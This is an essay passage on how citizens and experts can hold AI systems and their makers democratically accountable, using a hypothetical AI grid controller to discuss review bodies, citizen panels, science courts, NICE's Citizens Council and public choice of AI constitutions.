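If it costs £2 per household to cut the risk of a blackout from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, that is about £2,200 for each household spared a blackout. If cutting the risk further, to one in 100,000, cost another £2 per household, the figure would be about £22,000. Someone who would pay £5,000 to avoid a blackout should want the first improvement but not the second. The engineers supply the costs and probabilities, but the £5,000 is her own valuation.

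Christiano's account supports this kind of separation, because he holds that citizens should also choose the trade-offs between aims. Those decisions remain with citizens even when they appear as numbers in a technical document. By the same reasoning, if people object to sacrificing one district for the others, whatever it saves, their objection concerns an aim, and the experts have to look for means that respect it.

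Christiano also recognised that experts might quietly pursue aims of their own, and returned to this problem in *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012). He puts some hope in disagreement between experts and in people whose knowledge overlaps with theirs. An official may understand enough engineering to question an engineer, and a politician may understand enough of the official's work to question the official. Whether citizens can reasonably rely on such a chain is a separate problem. Christiano's division between aims and means at least gives a review body a clear task, which is to find where a specification's author has chosen an aim but presented it as a means.

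The calculation above still contains a hidden value choice, because it assumes that a blackout is equally bad for everyone. A ventilator user might put the loss far above £22,000, and a poor household might be unable to pay even £2 more. A real specification would also contain too many such choices for citizens to consider one at a time. Christiano expects parties and associations to combine people's aims into programmes they can vote on, but a party is unlikely to campaign on details such as whether a 50-minute power cut counts as a blackout.

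### A body that can only publish

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body whose only power is to publish. The October paper responds to a month in which AI executives called for slower development and said that no company could slow down alone. Under the proposal, developers and the organisations that fund, regulate or use their systems would answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

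An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power, already used or tested, to stop the system. A company that has neither used nor tested that power must say so. The proposed body would publish each answer with its own judgement and reasons, alongside the company's unedited reply. It would not examine AI models, issue certificates or stop anything.

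The proposal compares the review body with Sweden's Council on Legislation, a group of senior judges who comment publicly on bills before parliament votes. The judges can't block a bill, but a government that ignores them has to do so publicly. The comparison is encouraging, but a Swedish government also faces a parliamentary opposition and an election within a few years, while an AI company that ignored the review body would face neither.

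The body would clearly satisfy only one of Bovens's conditions, the one about passing judgement. Companies would have no duty to answer it, though it could publish a list of those that hadn't. The proposal also gives it no right to demand documents, and leaves consequences to others, mainly investors, customers and governments. Grant and Keohane would call these market and reputational accountability. Both can hurt a company, as Nike found when campaigners criticised conditions in its contractors' factories, but neither requires shareholders to care about the same things as people in the valley.

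Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They distinguish answerability, which means having to give an explanation, from accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to correction or sanction. If a record of a decision can change nothing, they write, the name on it "is decoration". They present publication as a first step that one company could take alone. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions, and laws would eventually make the arrangement binding.

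The body would also examine only part of what the valley needs to know. Caputo distinguishes between outsiders understanding the reasons and trade-offs behind a decision and identifying who was responsible for it. The body would mostly help with responsibility. The grid company could pass its review by naming the engineer who approved the specification, giving the date, reporting how many decisions changed after a challenge, and demonstrating a working off switch, and the valley could still lose 90 hours. Knowing the engineer's name would still help a regulator or a court that wanted to ask the engineer why.

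The proposed rules do more to protect the review body from the companies than to connect it to the public. Participating companies and investors would pay a levy into a pool, and no contributor could provide more than 20% of it. The five to seven members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. The body would have seats for people from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI, but none for the people AI systems affect. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

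### Authorisation, removal and blame

Nobody in the valley asked the review body to act for them, so a critic could object that it has no more right than the company to speak about their interests. Rubenstein's later article *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* answers a similar complaint about international charities, "Who elected Oxfam?" One of her cases is a 2010 American law on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Two foreign campaign groups led the push for it, and no Congolese voter had chosen either. Rubenstein argues that critics should ask whether such groups misuse their power rather than whether anyone elected them.

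A defender of the review body could likewise say that it doesn't have to represent the valley to report that the valley may lose 90 hours, just as an auditor doesn't have to represent shareholders to report that money is missing. This argument is convincing if the body only reports, but it weakens as the body gains power, because imposing a rule on people takes more authority than giving them information they can ignore. If a regulator had to follow the reviewers' recommendations, a parliament should first have voted to give them that role. The valley would be only 2% of the electorate behind that vote, but it authorises most public bodies in the same way.

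Removal is a harder problem, because ventilator users can't dismiss reviewers who ignore them. A defender would reply that residents can't dismiss judges either, and would be less safe if a majority could. Grant and Keohane note that a judge's duties include resisting the people who appointed her when their will conflicts with the law. Voters might also punish a reviewer for recommending expensive reserve plants, because they would see the higher bills but not the blackout the plants prevented. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s dismissal of vaccine advisers in 2025 shows the risk of making experts easy to remove.

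This is a good argument against dismissal at will, but it doesn't justify having no remedy. A trustee can breach a trust, and someone has to be able to say so. A law could set fixed terms, allow dismissal for stated causes, and require a fresh vote every few years to keep the body in existence. Dania also mentions asking the people represented for their consent after the fact. A random sample of residents could judge whether the body's reports had covered what mattered to them, and a poor result could require the appointment of new reviewers, which would give the valley a small sanction of its own.

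Critics can also argue that expert review lets legislators avoid blame too easily. Koenig-Archibugi reports that politicians sometimes delegate decisions for this reason. For two decades, MPs could criticise the price that NICE, England's medicines assessor, put on a year of healthy life, but they didn't have to vote on a figure themselves. An energy committee could likewise refer every complaint about power cuts to the reviewers.

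A supporter of review would answer that legislators are already avoiding the choice, and that without a review body the company makes it. A report on the 90 hours would at least let voters know this. A law could also discourage delay by having the controller's licence expire after two years unless the legislature had voted on how to share the cuts. But legislators could still point to the review as proof that someone was dealing with the problem. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats a warning by Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to appear accountable without being so. The objection is therefore most serious for a body that settles value choices itself, because legislators then have the least reason to return to them.

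### What each design supplies

| Design | Must the author explain itself? | Possible consequences | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator hired by the company | Only as far as the contract requires | The company's board may order changes | Accountability to the board |
| Body that only publishes | No, but it can name those that refuse | Lost reputation, investment or customers | A public explanation, with uncertain pressure to improve it |
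| Reviewer reporting to a regulator that must respond | Yes, by law | Refusal of a licence, fines or a new specification | Indirect public accountability |
| Reviewer that can refuse a licence | Yes, by law | Refusal by the reviewer | A strong check on the author, but reviewers who need a forum of their own |

The evaluator and the publishing body can both be useful without being democratic. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* lists eight kinds of accountability in democratic societies and notes that some of them aren't democratic in themselves. Shareholders and professional colleagues, for example, can restrain a company without speaking for the public. This is a form of accountability, but calling it democratic would be misleading.

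Expert scrutiny has the best claim to count as democratic accountability when the reviewer reports to a regulator, provided that the specification's author has to answer the reviewer's questions. The regulator must also be required to reply publicly to each finding, be able to act on it, and answer to politicians whom voters can remove. The experts would then supply questions and information, while elected people would remain responsible for the decision. If the politicians ignored the regulator, experts could still scrutinize the specification, but accountability would not extend beyond the regulator.

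A reviewer with the power to refuse a licence would protect the valley more quickly, especially if the regulator wanted to please the company. But the reviewer would then have to answer to someone for its own value choices. Another expert body could review it, but there is "no last checker, only the next one", as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, so someone would have to hold that body to account as well.

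Under all four designs, the valley's residents depend on someone else to act. A law could change this by letting, say, 200 of the valley's households force a public hearing where the company must defend the rule for sharing cuts and the regulator must give a decision. Residents could then start the process without a surrogate, though they would still need one to tell them about the 90 hours.

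## How can citizens check experts whose work they cannot follow?

Suppose a review body tells the valley's residents that the grid controller may leave them without power for 90 hours. They can't repeat the calculation, so they have to decide whether to believe it. If the reviewers also recommend a blackout limit, the residents could reasonably believe the calculation but reject the limit.

### Lafont's objection to blind deference

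In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont says that a person defers blindly to others if she has no reason to expect their decisions to match the ones she would make if she had the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly in this sense. Lafont thinks a political system gives up self-government if it expects citizens to defer blindly, whether to experts, a majority or a panel of ordinary people.

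Her definition concerns values more than knowledge. A resident who knows nothing about transformers isn't deferring blindly to an engineer if she has reason to think he shares her priorities. But if, for all she knows, he cares only about the region's total lost hours, she is deferring blindly, even if he is a better engineer.

In Lafont's view, it doesn't help that the expert is probably right. She imagines someone who accepts on authority that gene editing of human embryos should be legal. Gene editing might be permissible because it is harmless, or because the benefits to many people outweigh the risks to a few, and each reason would affect that person's other beliefs differently. Without knowing the reason, the person can obey the decision but can't make it their own.

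The political scientist Jane Mansbridge objects that deference isn't blind when people have authorised a body and can withdraw its authority. Lafont replies that, by this standard, a dictatorship that citizens could revoke would count as a democracy. Her reply doesn't fully answer the objection when a review body has a narrow job, since the power to dismiss it gives residents some protection. But residents can't tell from having that power whether the reviewers' next recommendation will reflect their values, which is what worries Lafont. She doesn't object to relying on others for information, so residents can accept the 90-hour figure if they have reason to trust the people who calculated it.

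### Tests that don't require expertise

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and their track records. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, adds tests of honesty and of how experts respond to criticism. She designed her criteria for someone with a high school education and access to the web.

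Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether the astronomer was right. Residents cannot check a blackout limit by watching on a single day. If one reviewer puts the yearly chance of a blackout at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in 100, their estimates imply a 99.9% and a 90% chance, respectively, of ten years without a blackout. Ten years without one would therefore favour the first reviewer by a factor of only 1.1. Residents could learn more by comparing the reviewers' forecasts of ordinary power cuts with what happened each winter. But no later event will show that an hour was the right threshold for a blackout.

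Credentials help citizens decide whom to ask about the proof or the world model. Anderson ranks people from those with no scientific training up to the leaders of a field, and would give much more weight to those who actively publish in it. She and Jongejan, who studied Dutch risk limits, both deny that scientists have special expertise in value judgements, so credentials won't help residents decide how to share power cuts.

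Agreement among experts is useful only if they are partly independent of each other. Goldman shows that a second expert's approval adds something only if

P(second approves | first approves, model sound) > P(second approves | first approves, model unsound)

Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound world models and 30% of unsound ones, and a resident starts by thinking that the grid's model is as likely to be sound as not. One approval raises her confidence to 75%. A second approval from an independent reviewer with the same accuracy raises it to 90%. If the second reviewer copies the first, her confidence stays at 75%, and 20 more copies wouldn't change it. A resident who understands neither model can still ask whether the second team built its own model or used the manufacturer's data.

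Anderson advises people to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts even if a few dissent, and to suspend judgement until a consensus exists. That is good advice about climate science, her main example, because readers can quickly find surveys of the published research. It is harder to follow for a new AI specification, which hardly anyone outside the company may have studied. A regulator who suspends judgement still has to decide whether to let the controller run in the meantime.

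Information about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can also check the interests behind *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI companies need much more outside auditing. Some of its authors work for organisations that do such work, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That is a reason to look for other evidence of how much auditing is needed, though the paper lists their employers on its first page and proposes requiring auditors to disclose financial ties. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect.

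The most promising test for value choices is how experts respond to criticism. In Anderson's example, someone claims that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads to modern whales, and the first person just repeats the claim. An observer who knows nothing about whales can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. Similarly, suppose a ventilator user says that a 50-minute power cut could kill her, and the manufacturer replies twice that the controller meets its specification. Her neighbours can see that the manufacturer hasn't answered her. A fluent company lawyer could give an answer that sounds responsive but is false. But if he claimed that every home ventilator has a two-hour battery, owners could check.

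This test requires a published exchange, and AI companies keep much of the relevant material secret. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most advanced AI systems, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would give the public a summary or redacted report and rate the audit at one of four levels, according to how much the auditors relied on the company's word. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. The rating would help residents, but they would also need to see the objections and answers about the valley.

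### Trust that depends on open argument

In *Critical Elitism* (2017), the political theorist Alfred Moore argues that expert authority depends on people being able to challenge it. A citizen who has no time to question the reviewers can still reasonably trust them if others are free to object and the reviewers have to answer them. Her silence then counts as a kind of consent, because she could have objected.

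One of Moore's cases began with an error in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report said that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, when it should have said that 55% is at risk of flooding. The Dutch agency responsible for the passage set up a website where anyone could report further errors, and a blog where its scientists debated with sceptics. Moore thinks this improved the agency's standing. He also advises expert groups not to claim more unity than they have, because critics will eventually discover the disagreements and use them against the group.

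The argument is weaker when one side has far more money. The grid controller's maker could submit hundreds of objections to a strict limit, many by good engineers, and a resident could mistake the quantity for serious doubt. Goldman's point about independence also applies to critics, since objections from ten consultants with the same client may carry no more weight than one.

*Three Models of Democratic Expertise* (Moore, 2020) describes associative expertise, in which a campaign group or other association organises expert knowledge around its members' aims. This also helps with Lafont's problem. If ventilator users hired their own engineer to read the specification, they would have reason to expect her to look for what matters to them, so they wouldn't be deferring blindly. She would be partisan, and other people should take that into account when they read her findings.

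### Citizen panels as sources of information

In 2015, the political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil suggested that citizens could also rely on a panel of randomly selected citizens who study a question and report to everyone else. Party leaders and lobbyists know more than most voters but have reasons to mislead them. Panel members have had time to question the experts, and most have no career that depends on the answer. Warren and Gastil think it can therefore be reasonable for other citizens to trust such panels for information.

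The main example is the Citizens' Initiative Review in Oregon, where voters decide many laws by referendum. In 2010 a panel of 24 voters spent five days studying a proposal for longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. The panel opposed it by 21 votes to 3 and wrote a page of findings and arguments for the official voters' guide. In an online experiment by Gastil and colleagues, about 40% of those who read the page supported the proposal, compared with about two-thirds of those who didn't. The proposal still passed with 57% of the vote, but fewer than half of Oregon's voters had heard of the panel.

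Lafont accepts panels that help people think about a question, but not ones that people simply follow. Unless a panel is unanimous, she argues, citizens have no more reason to assume that its majority shares their values than that its minority does. If 65% of voters who have thought about a policy support it, and voters who copy the panel push the result to 80%, opponents will get a misleading impression of public support.

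She also discusses a survey about citizens' assemblies by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien. Respondents were more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they thought its members were like them, even after the researchers accounted for whether respondents liked the result. They wanted members who were like them on the issue at stake, and many also wanted members from the opposing side. So a panel of ordinary people might not reassure a ventilator user if none of its members depended on a machine at home.

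A panel could meet much of Lafont's objection by reporting its members' reasons as well as the vote. For example, it could report that members who care most about preventing large disasters chose one limit, while those who count every death equally chose another. A reader could then side with the group whose reasons she shares.

### Whether expert judgements change opinion

Experiments with expert opinion have had weaker results than the Oregon experiment. In 2013 the economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the views of leading economists with those of a representative sample of Americans. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was largest where the economists agreed most with each other. Telling people what the economists thought made little difference. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that people doubted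 the assumptions behind the economists' answers. Their doubts may have been sensible, since an economist who says a trade policy makes a country better off is usually assuming something about the people who lose their jobs.

People seem more willing to accept experts' reports about facts than to change their policy preferences. In 2024 Bojana Večkalov and colleagues published an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Telling them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change clearly improved their estimates of that agreement. It had small effects on their beliefs and worry about climate change, and no direct effect on their support for public action. Both studies tested short messages, so they can't show what would happen after months of public argument, but they suggest that a review body shouldn't expect a one-line verdict on the grid controller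 to settle much.

Polls suggest that independent review is popular, though the results depend heavily on the wording. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

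Polls commissioned by opposing sides can produce very different results, as they did for SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required safety precautions and yearly outside audits for the largest AI models. A poll for one of the bill's sponsors found that 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test models for safety risks. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support for it after giving respondents a description that mentioned fines for small startups. Neither result is strong evidence of what voters would think after hearing both sides.

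The same caution applies to polls about independent verification organizations (IVOs), the outside assessors that California will designate under SB 813. The nonprofit Fathom, whose polling reported public support for IVOs, also sponsored the bill, which in California means that it proposed or promoted the bill as an outside group. A Senate analysis from January 2026, in CalMatters' records, lists Fathom and 21 individuals in support of an earlier version. Nine organizations opposed it, including the Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Fathom's figures could be accurate, but a poll from a group with no stake in the bill would be better evidence. Public support for having independent experts check AI also doesn't show whether people want those experts to choose the blackout limit.

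### NICE's Citizens Council

England's medicines assessor, NICE, gave members of the public a continuing role in advising on values. From 2002 its Citizens Council brought together about 30 people, chosen to reflect the population, for meetings of two or three days. They heard from experts, questioned them and wrote a report. NICE asked them about principles, such as whether a patient's age should matter or whether very rare diseases justify higher prices, rather than about particular drugs.

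Some of the advice had a visible effect. The council said that committees shouldn't value a year of life more at one age than another, but could consider age when it affects how well a treatment works, and NICE adopted a similar principle. In 2006 most members supported a "rule of rescue", under which the health service would sometimes spend more to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined because other, unidentified patients would lose care as a result. NICE published both responses with its reasons, so readers could see which value it had put first.

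Researchers who watched the council's early meetings, led by Celia Davies of the Open University, found less real deliberation than the organisers had hoped for. Questions such as "what is clinical need?" were very abstract, and presentations took up much of the time. The council's agenda was also limited. In 2008 NICE asked it when committees might approve treatments that cost more than the usual threshold, but not what the threshold should be. NICE later closed the council and now consults the public on selected topics through a programme called NICE Listens. If the body being advised can close its advisory panel, the panel may disappear without any public vote.

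### Science courts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution that would judge scientific disputes separately from the political decisions that depended on them. His proposal developed into the idea of a science court. Scientists on each side would present their case and cross-examine each other, and a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields would publish its conclusions about the facts. Politicians would then decide what to do. In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea.

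In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, which farmers feared would harm their health and their land. The court never sat because the two sides couldn't agree on its terms. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line and why it should cross their fields, which a court limited to scientific facts would have excluded. The valley's residents would probably have the same complaint about a court that could examine the controller's proof but not the rule for sharing power cuts.

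In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk keeps the public argument between experts but would give the verdict to a jury of randomly selected citizens. The hearing would cover the experts' assumptions and uncertainties as well as the facts. She says in Democracy Paradox's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy* (2021) that scientific findings may be reliable for now but are always incomplete. For the grid, one engineer could defend the sum of household-hours, another could show how it affects the valley, and jurors could ask both what they had left out.

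Pamuk's proposal fits value choices better than Kantrowitz's, but it is largely untested as a government institution. A contest between two sides can also leave out a third option, such as a cap on each household's losses. Lafont's objection also applies to the verdict, since residents would have no particular reason to follow a divided jury's majority.

### A citizen council on AI constitutions

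The companies that build advanced chatbots already write down the values they want their models to follow, in prose documents sometimes called constitutions. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions every two years. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of the three, but could still sell other models to everyone else.

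The council would select documents rather than draft them. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public could submit candidates, but a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. Council members would first receive three months of training, using materials compiled by experts in government and industry. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the submissions for missing parts and undue risks. It could also reconvene the council if AI capabilities changed.

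In a small precedent from 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution of its commercial models. This shows that a company can turn public views into training material, but also that it may keep little of the public's input when it alone decides.

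Frazier's council would have more power because federal money would depend on its choice. But the companies would help write its training materials and could submit most of the candidates, and a member who disliked every candidate couldn't write another. Frazier's employer, the Abundance Institute, opposed the January version of SB 813, which is relevant to his comparison of the council with expert-led oversight.

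Random selection can also miss small groups. If 2% of the population lived in places like the valley, a council of 100 would have a 13% chance of including none of them, and a council of 30 would have a 55% chance. If one person in 1,000 used a home ventilator, even a council of 100 would have about a 90% chance of including none of them. Reserved seats or invited witnesses would reduce this problem, but someone would first have to notice that these people have something at stake.

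### One limit, four steps

Choosing a risk curve for the grid shows how experts, citizens and elected politicians could divide the work. If the curve is a line through the British limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, the controller passes if the exponent is below about 1.3 and fails if it is higher.

First, two teams of experts would each build a world model and publish the controller's verdict under every proposed limit, along with who gains and who loses. Residents could add a proposal, such as a cap on the hours of power any household may lose. This step fails if the second team borrows the first team's model, because the public then learns almost nothing from their agreement. It also fails if nobody proposes the cap. People who don't know how the controller shares out power cuts can't ask for a different rule, so the teams would need a duty to search for missing options.

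A panel of perhaps 40 residents, including people from the valley and users of medical equipment, would then question both teams and the manufacturer in public. Suppose 24 members favour an exponent of 2 because they dread a disaster that kills 1,000 people, while 16 favour an exponent of 1 because they think every death counts equally. The panel would publish both sets of reasons. It could fail by turning them into a single recommendation, such as a compromise exponent of 1.5. That exponent would allow only about 2.2 such disasters in a million years, and the controller's proven frequency is four in a million, so the controller would be rejected, just as it would be under an exponent of 2.

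The legislature would next adopt one limit, or have the regulator do so, and answer the main objections in writing. Elected politicians are better placed than the panel to make this decision because voters choose them partly for their values, so at least their supporters have reason to expect them to share their own. But the politicians will already know which controllers pass. A minister who wanted this controller running before winter could choose an exponent of 1.2 and find a principle to justify it afterwards. The published verdicts wouldn't stop her, but they would show that her number was just below the point where the controller fails. There is also a risk that nobody decides, so the law should specify whether the controller stays off the grid until someone does.

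Finally, the decision would include a review date, perhaps two years later. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For the grid, a software update or a sharp rise in the number of home ventilators could trigger an earlier review. Two years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the limit was right, so the reviewers should focus on ordinary power cuts, complaints and any harm not considered when the limit was set. By then the operator may have closed its old control room and dismissed the staff who ran it. If the licence continues when a review is late, the operator will have little reason to hurry.
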